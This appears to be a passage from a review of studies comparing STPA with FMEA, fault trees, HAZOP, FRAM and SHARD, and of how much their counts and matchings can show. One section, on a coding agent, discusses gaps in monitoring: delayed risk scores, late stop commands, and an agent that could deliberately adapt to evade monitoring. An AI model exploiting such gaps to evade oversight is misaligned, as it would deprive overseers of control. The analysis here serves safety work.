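Counting also rewards quantity, since a group that split one requirement into three would have raised its own share and lowered everyone else's. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner do not describe a rule for how finely to divide requirements, or a check on whether the requirements were correct or important. They also don't say whether the person who counted knew which method had produced each list.

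Coverage is harder to inflate this way, because splitting a requirement does not create a new type. STPA's lead over FMEA is much smaller on this measure, at 0.700 against 0.633. The types came partly from a NASA guidebook and partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws. That classification is part of the theory behind STPA, so any bias in the choice of types would favour STPA.

### Nine lists instead of 21 students

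Each group handed in one joint list per session, so the effectiveness result is based on nine lists, three for each method. Recomputing the tests from the recovered scores gives exactly the published p-values for effectiveness (0.044, 0.001 and 0.021) if one treats the nine recall scores as independent observations, ignores group and system, and does not correct for testing three pairs of methods.

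That correction matters here because three comparisons give three chances of a significant result by luck. A simple and rather strict correction multiplies each p-value by three. The difference between STPA and FTA is still significant after this correction (p = 0.003), but the differences between STPA and FMEA (p = 0.063) and between FMEA and FTA (p = 0.132) are not. For coverage, the same uncorrected test gives p = 0.59 for STPA against FMEA, so the experiment does not show that STPA covers more types of requirement than FMEA.

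Differences between the groups might also explain the result. Three groups, three methods and three systems make 27 possible combinations, and the experiment covered nine. The design's main strength is that every group used every method once, so a group that was better throughout would have raised the average for all three methods equally. This works less well if a group's ability varied from system to system. For example, only group B applied STPA to the collision avoidance system. If it did well there, the reason could be that STPA suits that sort of system or that group B included the one aerospace engineering student, and the nine lists aren't enough to tell which.

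The recovered scores support STPA slightly. STPA had the largest share on all three systems, and a different group used it each time, so one strong group could not have produced the result. If the method made no difference and each group had an equal chance of coming first on each system, STPA would come first all three times with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.04. This is some evidence of a real effect, but much less than the published 0.001 suggests.

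### Students, training and the choice of systems

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner name several limits of their experiment. The participants were few, and students may not represent professionals, although the master's students were close to entering the industry. The experimenters might have influenced the work, so they gave written instructions and tried the procedure in a pilot study. Groups might have learned from earlier sessions or exchanged results, which the experimenters asked them not to discuss. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner still favoured STPA because it seemed to be the most thorough method, and they judged that high recall and coverage probably matter more than time in safety-critical systems.

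Two of these limits deserve more attention than the paper gives them. The three people in the pilot study, whose suggestions shaped the training, all had a good background in STPA, and one of them developed software for it. Abdulkhaleq wrote his dissertation on an STPA-based approach, with Leveson as his co-advisor. People who know one method especially well may unintentionally teach it better than the others. That is a good reason for a team with no stake in STPA to replicate the experiment, though it doesn't mean that anyone deliberately biased it.

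The short training is harder to interpret. STPA teachers would not regard the Stuttgart students as competent. Thomas says proper STPA training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, and he calls the analysis people can do after a tutorial of less than five and a half hours "superficial". Thomas and Van Houdt add that STPA teams typically need an experienced facilitator and have limited success without one. The students had two hours of training and no such facilitator.

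The students were beginners at all three methods, and they did better with STPA than with FMEA or FTA. Supporters of STPA can take encouragement from this, and the students might have done better still with more practice, but practice also helps with FMEA and FTA. The experiment compared what novices could do after two hours. It doesn't show whether the gap between the methods would grow or shrink as the analysts became experts, which a company needs to know if it wants to replace an experienced FMEA team.

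None of the three systems contained machine learning. The door controller, anti-lock braking system and collision avoidance system all follow rules that engineers wrote down. Each also has sensors, a controller and something to control, which makes the STPA diagram easy to draw. The train doors were already a familiar example among STPA's developers, and Abdulkhaleq and Wagner cite a 2011 paper by Thomas and Leveson for them. A prompt filter is different because nobody can list the rules it uses to recognise slang, and it may behave differently after each retraining.

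The students analysed only software controllers, not managers, specification teams or monthly reports. This meant STPA could not outperform the other methods through wider scope alone, but the experiment also did not test the claim about organisational hazards.

### The search for a replication

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner planned to repeat their evaluation with safety experts in industry, but the work that followed was the three demonstrations in Abdulkhaleq's dissertation. Searches of the web, a preprint server and PubMed found no replication of the Stuttgart experiment and no other controlled experiment in which some participants used STPA and others used an older method. The searches were not exhaustive and could have missed a study in a company report or a less accessible journal. Leveson's slides for INCOSE refer to "controlled studies" in the plural, but the searches found only this one.

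A later Stuttgart experiment, reported in *Combining STPA and BDD for Safety Analysis and Verification in Agile Development* (Wang and Wagner, 2018), compared two ways of testing software after an STPA analysis. It involved 44 students and two small robotic driving systems. All the students received the same kind of STPA report, with 30 unsafe control actions, and had to check whether the software prevented those actions. Half wrote their tests in a structured "given, when, then" format known as behaviour-driven development, and the other half used ordinary acceptance testing. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed, thoroughness or the faults they caught, although the structured format made communication easier. Because every student started from an STPA report, the experiment does not show whether STPA finds more than FMEA.

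In the pilot study, Wang and Wagner handed out a full STPA report and found that it was too complicated for inexperienced students, who spent too long extracting what they needed. For the main experiment, they cut the report down to the unsafe control actions and the controller details that the students needed for their tests.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. It suggests testing whether the extension works better than plain STPA by comparing the number of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, the complexity of the diagrams and the effort required, but reports no such comparison. It also proposes a more demanding check that compares the causes analysts identified with the hazards people reported over the system's lifetime. That would show whether a longer list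 contains more of the problems that really occur, which the Stuttgart scores cannot show.

Some controlled experiments on hazard analysis have used better measures. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013), 18 participants from universities and industry solved aviation tasks with ordinary fault trees and with a newer version that ties the tree to the components of a design. The researchers counted both correct and incorrect solutions, so a method could not score well by producing many wrong answers. They found no significant difference between the two methods, even though the participants rated the newer one as clearer, more consistent and easier to maintain. This is a reason not to read much into the Stuttgart students' opinion that STPA is more applicable than FMEA.

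The Stuttgart experiment has not been repeated, and it did not measure precision, the share of an analyst's findings that are real. Security researchers have done both with STRIDE, a method that takes analysts through six types of attack on a software design. Scandariato and colleagues measured its precision in one study, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) later repeated a different experiment, which Tuma and Scandariato had published in 2018.

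## Two methods on one system without controls: driver assistance, aircraft, medicine and nuclear power

Same-system comparisons lack the controls of the Stuttgart experiment, but many of them cover equipment in service, and some of the analysts had decades of experience. The comparisons reach conflicting conclusions about STPA, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set them up.

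### One collision avoidance system, analysed twice

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. They concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results".

The STPA came first, and Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014) report it in *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*. Two of them, with at most five years' experience in the field, spent about a week looking for unsafe commands and two weeks on the causes, alongside other work. They examined 14 commands and signals and arrived at 22 findings.

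For the later comparison, Armin Beer, a consultant with some 20 years in industry, did the FMEA. He had the same system documents, which came from patents and published descriptions, but did not see the STPA results. His FMEA had 21 rows. The researchers estimated that the two analyses took about equally long, but nobody timed them precisely. Sulaman, who had worked on the STPA, then matched the two lists, and Beer checked the matches and added one, so nobody independent of the analyses decided which findings were the same.

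The paper reports 13 findings from both methods, nine from STPA alone and eight from FMEA alone. The figure for STPA alone should be 11. Two STPA findings were broad enough to match two FMEA rows each, so the 13 shared FMEA rows correspond to only 11 of the 22 STPA findings. The percentages in the paper's breakdown by type also fit 11 rather than nine. The table below converts them back into counts, and one finding can belong to several types.

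| Type of problem | STPA only (11) | Both (11) | FMEA only (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this mapping, the superset claim failed in practice, because the STPA analysts missed eight of Beer's 21 rows. One of the eight was a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. Another was an attacker posing as a measuring device.

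The theory behind STPA also predicts that its extra findings will mostly concern interactions. Only two of the 11 findings unique to STPA did, compared with three of the 11 that both methods produced. None of the findings unique to FMEA concerned interactions, which fits this prediction, but with numbers this small, reclassifying a single item would change the comparison. The two methods also shared fewer than half of the component-failure findings, nine of 21.

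STPA did better at identifying causes. Beer usually entered one or two causes per row, such as a software defect, while the STPA analysts listed several, including lost and delayed signals. Some of the extra detail is repetition, because "communication error" and "delayed communication" recur throughout the STPA table. The detail is still useful, because an engineer who reads only that the software may be defective has no particular reason to check what happens when a correct message arrives late.

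### How much the matching decided

Sulaman and colleagues give no written rule for when two findings count as the same, and some of their decisions are debatable. They list Beer's row on an erroneous radar and camera as unique to FMEA. They list the STPA finding about incorrect input from object detection as unique to STPA, although it gives malfunctioning cameras and radar as causes. They also treat a brake controller that fails to activate the brakes and a missing brake signal as different findings, each unique to one method. A third FMEA row, on faulty vehicle sensors, has no match, although an STPA finding covers the same sensors.

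If these three pairs count as matches, the findings unique to FMEA fall from eight to five and those unique to STPA from 11 to nine. A stricter reader could also remove matches. For example, the published mapping pairs a missing command to apply the brakes with frequent restarts of the whole system. These are the same problem only in that either could leave the car unable to brake when it needs to.

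Leveson's objection that comparisons often use inexperienced STPA analysts partly applies here. At least five of the 14 "commands" were information, such as the status of the vehicle or of an object ahead. STPA analysts would normally treat these as feedback and examine them as possible causes of an unsafe command. The analysts also did not include the driver among their three controllers, so they had little reason to ask why a driver might brake late or override the system at the wrong moment. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that neither method produced a human-error finding because the system involves little human input, but the choice of controllers is at least as likely an explanation.

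The study compared two beginners using STPA with a veteran, Beer, using FMEA, and the results were about even. A more experienced team might therefore have done better with STPA, and some of what Beer found may be due to his experience rather than to FMEA.

Sulaman and colleagues also rated each step of both methods, with the STPA analyst rating STPA and the FMEA analyst rating FMEA. They used criteria from the technology acceptance model, which explains people's use of a tool by how useful and easy to use they believe it is. Both analysts found the first steps easy, but the STPA analyst found it hard to identify causes and design countermeasures.

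Sun, Li and Zio used the same model to judge HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM and STPA on automatic emergency braking. They judged HAZOP easier to conduct and communicate than STPA, which is useful to a company choosing a method its engineers will accept. The ratings measure opinions of the methods rather than hazards found, so they do not show which method would lead those engineers to more hazards.

### Aircraft, spacecraft and radiotherapy

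Several comparisons favour STPA much more clearly, two of which Sulaman and colleagues summarise. Fleming and colleagues used STPA to analyse a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, where controllers have no radar to keep them apart. They identified 19 safety requirements that appeared in neither of the two official analyses. Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed Japanese craft that carried cargo to the International Space Station. They reported finding every cause listed in the fault-tree analysis used for certification, along with further causes in the software, design and integration.

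Leveson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014 about an aircraft wheel brake. They compared their STPA with the results of ARP 4761, the standard safety assessment process for civil aircraft, which combines several older methods, including fault trees and FMEA.

In all three cases the older analysis already existed when the researchers carried out the STPA. That order favours STPA even if the two methods are equally good. Suppose a system has 100 hazards and a team using either method has a 0.6 probability of finding each one. The first team will find about 60. A second team working independently will also find about 60, of which about 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 will be new. The researchers can truthfully report that the second method found 24 hazards that the first had missed. The first team will also have found about 24 hazards that the second missed, but the researchers will learn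 this only if they check for it.

The advantage grows if the second team has read the first team's results. It can then add its own 24 to the original 60, for a total of 84, and appear to have found everything the older method found and more. Ishimatsu and colleagues reported this pattern. Their result may reflect a real strength of STPA, but the order of the analyses could also have produced it. Beer's FMEA was also the second analysis, but he had not seen the earlier results, and the researchers counted what each method missed.

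Analysts also differ in their ties to a method. Leveson and Thomas were co-authors of both studies that Sulaman and colleagues summarise, and Leveson led the wheel brake comparison. Sulaman and colleagues observe that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people involved in developing STPA. Such ties could bias a comparison even when the analysts are honest. People who expect a method to work may search longer when using it, give its findings the benefit of the doubt, or lose interest in a study that finds no difference between the methods.

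However, a method's developers are also likely to be unusually good at using it. When Leveson's team does well with STPA, its skill may explain the result as much as its allegiance does, and a comparison with one team per method can't separate the two. Nuclear researchers have used a better design to test a different kind of method. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) compared predictions of human error with the performance of operating crews on a plant simulator. Several teams applied each method, so the researchers could separate differences between methods from differences between analysts.

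The scope of each analysis also affects which method a comparison favours. A comparison in radiotherapy favoured STPA over FMEA, and another favoured it over functional hazard analysis, in which analysts consider what would happen if each system function were lost or malfunctioned. A process FMEA may cover a patient's radiotherapy from the first scan to the last treatment. An STPA of the same clinic can also include hospital managers and equipment suppliers, and that wider scope alone could produce extra findings.

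Scope can also favour the older method. Beer's FMEA has a row on the attacker because he included security. The STPA analysts were not looking for attacks, so their failure to list one is little evidence of whether STPA can handle them.

### A blind test on a nuclear plant's cooling system

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, avoided several of these problems by testing STPA on a fault that had already occurred. EPRI staff described the test to a committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the transcript appears in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

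The system pumps cooling water into a reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump. The steam admission valve opens to start the turbine, and the governor valve regulates its speed. Because the designers knew that admission valves leak, they programmed the controller to close the governor valve if the turbine reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before the controller had received a signal to start. A switch sent that signal, called the enable, once the admission valve was 17 per cent open.

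At one plant the admission valve was leaking, and the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute when the operators began a routine test. They did not know the turbine was turning because their display showed water flow, not turbine speed. When they started the system, the turbine passed 1,000 revolutions per minute before the admission valve was 17 per cent open. The controller closed the governor valve, and the system shut itself down. The same thing happened when they tried again.

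Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, Blandine Antoine, without telling them about the event. Two or three days later they returned a list of things that could make the system behave incorrectly. The list included a delayed enable signal, which the plant had identified as the root cause of the event. The plant had since changed the system so that the signal no longer waited for the switch.

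This is stronger evidence than the aircraft comparisons because Thomas and Antoine were blinded and could not steer their analysis towards the answer. The hazard had already shut down a safety system, so they did not have to persuade anyone that it was real. They also did not need to decide whether an extra finding was important or just made the list longer.

They still had to decide what counted as finding the cause. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) reproduces part of the analysis. That part lists the late enable as a possible cause of one unsafe control action, a command to open the governor valve further when the turbine is already running too fast. The hazard in that case is equipment damage. In the actual event, the governor valve closed when the plant needed it open. Geddes told the committee that the analysis had also identified closing the valve at the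 wrong time as hazardous, but that the team had worked through only the opening command in full. STPA passed if naming the root cause is enough, but the published extract doesn't show whether the analysts also described how the late signal would shut the pump down.

The test also provides little evidence about the other methods. Geddes said that neither a design FMEA nor a fault tree would show how the event happened, but he already knew how it happened, and he didn't describe a blind team that had tried FMEA and failed. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* call the work a blind study of multiple methods, but the account given to the committee describes blinding only for the STPA analysts. Committee member John Stetkar said that designers of emergency diesel generators had learned 50 years earlier to bypass this kind of protective function. An analyst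 with that experience might have found the problem using any method.

In a second EPRI example, at another plant, technicians replacing a failed communication module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the cabinet's backplane, the board that connects its modules. The short circuit disabled a second module and cut one half of the control system off from the other. Pumps stopped, and the plant shut down. EPRI's design FMEA had missed the backplane as a possible failure, although people with about 30 years' experience had worked on the analysis. A HAZOP led by a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce identified it.

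The order of the analyses matters a lot in this case, because the EPRI team did the HAZOP after completing the FMEA and after a fault tree had shown that losing two communication modules was enough to cause trouble. Geddes said they wanted to see whether another method would find the event that the plant had reported. The HAZOP may have found it because the guide words led the team to ask the right question, because the team knew from the fault tree which part of the system to examine, or because people in the room knew what had happened.

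In its guideline, EPRI recommends combining methods rather than choosing one. For instance, analysts could use fault trees to find the equipment behaviour that would endanger the plant, then STPA to find how the digital controls could cause it. Another committee member, Dennis Bley, approved of using several tools but warned against giving them to separate groups, because somebody has to understand how the whole system fits together.

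The NRC later tried STPA itself. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports that about 60 staff took part in seminars and workshops, and that participants used the method to find real flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. As in the FAA review, a fresh team guided by an STPA expert was looking at systems that others had already analysed. The staff listed the analysts' competence as a source of uncertainty and said they did not yet understand well what determines the quality of an STPA.

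### Driver assistance and the closed box

Of the systems in these comparisons, driver assistance is the closest to AI. A car may use a neural network trained on images to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles. A hazard analysis of such a car tests the method on AI only to the extent that the analysts examine that network.

Sulaman and colleagues note that object detection can be very simple or very complex, and they chose the simple version. Their analysis treats the radar, camera and other sensors as a single box that sends a signal to the collision controller. STPA yields findings about a signal that is missing, wrong or late, and FMEA yields a row about a device that fails or gives an erroneous reading. These findings would be the same whether the box contained a neural network or hand-written rules.

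The causes differ. A trained network might miss cyclists at night because its training images included few of them, or it might start missing them after an update that improved its average accuracy. Either can happen without a broken sensor or a coding error. Both sets of analysts listed hardware faults, software defects and communication problems as reasons for faulty object detection, but not gaps in the training data. Their comparison is useful evidence about the control system around a perception component, but it does not test how well either method helps analysts find hazards that come from learning.

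## Comparisons on systems built around machine learning

Searches up to December 2026 found several studies in which researchers applied STPA and at least one other method to the same AI system, but none was a controlled comparison. These limited searches covered a preprint server, the general web and PubMed, but not the talks at MIT's STAMP workshops, so they could have missed a controlled study.

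### A text-to-image product under FMEA and STPA

The comparison with the most nearly equal conditions is a 2023 study in which Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a product that lets visual artists generate images from text prompts. They did this to see whether the unmodified methods could identify social and ethical risks in addition to technical ones.

The researchers gathered their knowledge of the system from others, whereas analysts who use these methods normally know it from the inside. They held workshops with 15 artists from six countries, who described how they used such models and what harms they saw in them. They also interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated the models, or managed their release. They filled some of the remaining gaps from published documents. One of these, the data card for Google's text-to-image model Parti, lists the steps for filtering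 the training data. They used all this material in both the FMEA and the STPA.

Rismani led every analysis, and three co-authors commented on drafts. She applied each method to three parts of the product's life, which the paper calls scopes. In the data processing scope, engineers filter source data to make a training set. In the integration scope, a prompt filter, an image model and an image check become one product. In the last scope, a filmmaker uses the product to draft a storyboard for a client. Each method took her 10 to 12 hours per scope.

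Here the same person used both methods, with the same information and about the same amount of time. This avoids some of the problems with the driver-assistance comparison, where a veteran did the FMEA and two relative beginners did the STPA. But the two analyses weren't independent, because Rismani could hardly forget a problem she had thought of during one when she did the other. The paper does not give the order in which she used the methods.

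The two methods produced the same total:

| Scope | Covered by the FMEA | Failure modes | Covered by the STPA | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 6 of 6 filtering steps | 22 | 4 of 6 control actions | 22 |
| Integration | 3 of 3 functions | 14 | 6 of 6 control actions | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 3 of 7 steps | 11 | 3 control actions | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

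The tie is weak evidence about the methods because the researchers' choice of scope largely fixed these numbers. For data processing, the FMEA covered the six filtering steps listed in the data card. For each step, Rismani could ask whether the filter did nothing, did too little or did too much. That accounts for 6 × 3 = 18 failure modes, and four kinds of unintended behaviour bring the total to 22. If the data card had listed eight steps, the same three questions would have produced 24 failure modes, plus any unintended behaviours.

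The STPA diagram for the same scope contained six control actions. The researchers analysed four and left out the other two because they concerned the collection of source data. The four yielded 22 unsafe control actions, so the other two would have added 11 at the same rate. In the filmmaker's scope, the FMEA covered only entering prompts, generating images and selecting them. These three steps yielded 11 failure modes, and the four omitted steps would have added about 15 at the same rate. With both gaps filled, the totals would have been about 62 failure modes and 58 unsafe control actions, instead of 47 each. Both the tie and this hypothetical lead for FMEA depend on what the researchers chose to analyse, so they are weak evidence of how the methods compare.

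Both methods identified filters that remove too much or too little. Both also revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text could remove newly coined English words, a problem the researchers had not seen discussed for text-to-image models. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on the filtered data might serve artists from those groups badly. This finding came from a routine question about a filtering step, which shows that FMEA can identify a social risk like this one without modification.

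Only the STPA included the possibility that the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements would deliver the filtering requirements too late for the product team to use. The STPA of the integrated product also traced a badly chosen limit on the image model to missing feedback. The product team adjusted the model without seeing the results of the image check, which another team had designed.

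STPA's supporters expect it to find organisational problems like these, but the two analyses started from different descriptions of the system. The STPA diagram included the two teams as controllers, while the FMEA for data processing began with six automatic filters. If the FMEA had included "set the filtering requirements" as a step, the analysts could have considered what happens when somebody completes that step late. The published FMEA still came close to the problem, since one row gives the absence of a requirement to filter sensitive data as the cause of a failure. However, that row then lists the existing check without explaining why nobody set the requirement, whereas the STPA treated giving requirements as an action to examine.

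Rismani and colleagues describe additional findings from STPA but don't report which findings came only from FMEA, so readers of the main text can't check the superset claim's prediction that STPA covered everything in the FMEA. The researchers also count it in STPA's favour that all 22 unsafe control actions for data processing linked to at least one hazard. STPA requires that link, so any correctly done STPA would produce the same result.

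The researchers call their analyses illustrative and incomplete. Four of them had used the two methods in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analyses. The researchers checked their findings against published discussion of text-to-image models. This comparison can show that a finding is plausible or new, but not that the problem will occur.

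They also suggest that people who know one process well could do an FMEA of it, and people with a view of the whole product could do the STPA, preferably earlier, because a system's structure is harder to change later. This is sensible advice, but the study did not test it, since one person did both analyses.

### Three systems methods on a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, FRAM and System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to their generic AI company and its coding agent. STECA examines an early description of how a system is supposed to work and looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. AI companies do not publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and regulations.

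They also considered HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and two relatives of the fault tree, but excluded them all without trying them. They argue that fault trees trace harm to failed parts and need an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist if a company loses control of its AI gradually. HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent rather than an adversary. FMEA lists the failures of individual components and is less suited to risks that emerge when components interact.

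The objection to fault trees is reasonable for slow changes that have no obvious starting point. The objection to HAZOP is weaker, because the researchers acknowledge that FRAM has a similar limitation. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. The researchers kept FRAM but applied it only to scenarios without such an agent, and they could have done the same with HAZOP.

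HAZOP would probably have led to at least one of Carlucci and colleagues' findings. The FRAM model divides the work into six activities with named inputs and outputs. One activity monitors the agent's sessions and sends a risk score to the people and programs that decide whether to accept the agent's code. A HAZOP analyst who applied the guide word "late" to that score would ask what happens if it arrives after the code has been accepted. Carlucci and colleagues found the same problem without HAZOP when they noted that monitoring takes place after a session has ended.

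Their description of FMEA fits the version that starts from components better than the one that starts from steps of work. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports that FMEA adapted to machine-learning development has moved from a conceptual framework to practical use. This makes FMEA a reasonable candidate for a trial on a coding agent, though it does not show that the method would work well there.

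The three methods that the researchers did use produced different kinds of output:

| Method | Starting point | Question | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | A written account of the intended controls | Is the arrangement complete and consistent? | About 50 items on completeness and consistency |
| STPA | A diagram with three controllers | When would a control action be unsafe, and why? | Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios, linked to eight hazards |
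| FRAM | Six linked activities | How could ordinary variation combine into harm? | Four patterns |

One STECA item is that the published documents name an authority that can widen the use of an AI system but none that can narrow it. One STPA finding is that the oversight team tells an agent to stop only after the agent has produced harmful output. In one FRAM pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and checks whether the code matches the explanation, instead of judging the code independently.

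Carlucci and colleagues conclude that each method produces a different class of finding and that the methods are most useful together. The findings in the examples do differ in form (a gap in a document, an unsafe command and a gradual drift), and they could lead to different remedies. It is less clear how much the underlying problems differ.

Delayed monitoring appears in all three analyses. Under STECA, the researchers questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was acceptable given how fast an agent can act. Under STPA, a delayed signal was one reason for the late stop command. Under FRAM, the delay meant code could go in before the risk score arrived. The researchers present such connections as evidence that the methods complement each other. Someone who counted problems instead of entries might record these findings as one problem found by three methods.

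The analyses also weren't independent. The researchers aligned FRAM's six activities with the STPA diagram, and each of the four FRAM patterns refers to hazards from the STPA list. This makes the results easier to combine, but it means the study can't show what a separate FRAM team would have found.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models in all three analyses. In the STPA, they used one model to generate loss scenarios for each unsafe control action and another instance to group them into types. In the FRAM analysis, they used a model to help identify links between activities and to suggest possible patterns. They acknowledge that this help can skew which scenarios and patterns receive attention. Some of the difference between the STPA and FRAM findings could therefore come from the researchers' prompts and the models' output rather than from the methods.

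They name other limits. They had only public documents, although FRAM is meant for observing work directly. They kept the models simple, and they accept that other analysts would plausibly have identified different hazards. They had to override FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because they were analysing an AI agent. They did not confirm that any of the problems occur in a real company, and they declined to rank them because they had no data on frequency or consequences. They also discarded two early FRAM patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. Reporting these discarded findings makes the comparison more credible, and few other comparisons do it.

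The researchers suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can inform the next. They ran the three in parallel and leave testing this order to future work. Their study gives a company reasons to look beyond tests of the model itself, but no evidence on whether STPA does better than FMEA, HAZOP or fault trees.

### Robots that support and dress people

The two robot studies do include an older method. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD, the software version of HAZOP, together with STPA on MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that hold patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. Radiographers can't support the patients themselves because of the radiation. The researchers describe MammoBot as embodied AI, but their account mainly covers sensors, arms and control logic and does not describe a trained model.

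They worked with radiographers, robotics specialists and representatives of patients to draw a diagram of the procedure's eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. A group that included clinicians, engineers and legal experts then took each action and decision in the diagram and applied whichever of SHARD's five guide words made sense for it. One deviation was the arms starting to move before the system had confirmed the patient's posture.

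The STPA covered the same eight stages but considered only what radiographers and patients might do. For example, a radiographer might accept a posture before the patient had settled, or a patient might move before the arms had returned to a safe position. The researchers added seven errors that could happen at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much. They say they did not repeat the technical faults from the SHARD analysis because they wanted the STPA to focus on people.

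This was a narrow use of STPA. The robot's software also gives commands, and in an ordinary STPA the analysts would treat it as a controller and identify when those commands would be unsafe. Some of the listed user errors are not control actions. Misreading a status indicator, for example, would normally appear in a loss scenario as the reason for an unsafe action. The study therefore gives little indication of what analysts would find in a full STPA of MammoBot.

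The researchers used the findings to revise 19 existing requirements for the robot and write eight new ones. They recorded which analysis had mainly prompted each change, which gives the following counts:

| Requirements | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

SHARD's larger total is not evidence that it works better, because it covered technical faults as well as some human ones, including late confirmations and incorrect inputs, while the STPA had to exclude technical faults. It is also uncertain which method should be credited with some requirements. The paper's table credits SHARD alone with a new requirement that the system wait for a minimum period after a change of posture before it plans a movement or allows an X-ray. However, the paper's discussion of the STPA includes the same kind of waiting period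 among the constraints that the STPA supports. Moving that requirement to "both" would change the totals to 12, 7 and 8.

Stefanakos and colleagues write that combining SHARD and STPA revealed hazards that would probably have stayed hidden if they had used either method alone. The combination did reveal more than either analysis did separately. But the researchers had told the STPA analysts to skip technical faults, so the absence of those faults from the STPA list does not show that STPA would have missed them.

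An earlier study, which the mammography researchers cite, divided the work in the same way. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, analysed a two-armed robot that helps people put on a jacket or a surgical gown. They used SHARD for errors by the robot and STPA for errors by the user. One researcher did both analyses, and another then assessed how well the methods had worked.

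The researchers found SHARD good for following the flow of the software but superficial on some human aspects. They then tried STPA to see whether it would bring out more. Their assessment is some evidence of a real difference between the methods, because they had just used SHARD. However, they had set up the SHARD analysis to examine what the robot could get wrong, "not the user". SHARD might have produced more about users if they had applied its guide words to users' actions, such as "early" to a person who raises an arm before the robot is ready.

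The study reports 105 hazards from robot errors, identified with SHARD, and 41 from user errors. These counts do not show that SHARD found more than twice as many hazards, because the 105 largely reflects the size of the diagram. According to the paper, the analyst applied five guide words to each of 20 points in the robot's sequence of actions, which would produce 100 entries; 21 points would produce exactly 105. The total may also include entries that the analyst did not consider dangerous, since every entry received a severity rating and one possible rating was "no hazard".

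Delgado Bellamy and colleagues describe what the two methods together may have missed. The analyses did not cover harm to pets or relatives who come near the robot. The researchers also had trouble analysing the timing of joint actions and effects that build up over months. For example, a robot that helps too often could make a person more dependent on it, even though each act of help is harmless. They suggest adding a guide word such as "periodically" and asking healthcare experts to judge the effect of repetition. Even with two methods, the researchers still had to decide whom and what to include.

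Later work uses the results to derive requirements rather than to compare the methods. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) refers to 146 hazard-derived requirements for robot-assisted dressing. This total equals 105 plus 41, so the two lists appear to have been combined without removing duplicates. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) also starts from a SHARD and STPA analysis of dressing. It notes that the analysis relied on simplified scenarios and describes trials in which people dressed other people, which the researchers used to refine the requirements. Such trials could also help compare the methods, because they are a source of problems that neither method generated, but the researchers did not use them this way.

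### A near miss with an underwater vehicle

Two papers led by Yi Qi examine the inside of a trained model, which none of the studies discussed so far does. They come close to comparing HAZOP and STPA on the same kind of system.

In 2022, Qi and colleagues published a hierarchical HAZOP of an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and the YOLO object detector to find a dock. At the system level, they noted that the vehicle might follow an erratic path if camera data stopped arriving. Within the model, they noted that unsuitable settings could cause it to lose information from the image. They left STPA to future work.

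The next year, Qi, Dong and colleagues introduced DeepSTPA in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). DeepSTPA extends STPA by adding the development process and the layers of the model to the control structure. They applied it to YOLO on an underwater vehicle and to an emergency brake controlled by a program that learns from rewards and penalties. The paper gives only the braking analysis and refers readers to the project's website for the underwater one. Neither paper compares the hierarchical HAZOP with DeepSTPA on the underwater vehicle.

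The 2023 paper compares DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA, using the emergency-braking analysis in Sun, Li and Zio's *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* as the ordinary version. That analysis covers a basic system of sensors, controller and actuators, while the DeepSTPA analysis covers a brake built around a learned controller, so the two differ in system as well as method.

The researchers then rated both methods on six attributes. They judged that STPA identified hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but that DeepSTPA was more difficult and took more time. They did not count the hazards, use independent raters or carry out a new STPA of the learned brake. They say the result is unsurprising because DeepSTPA's diagram contains more control actions.

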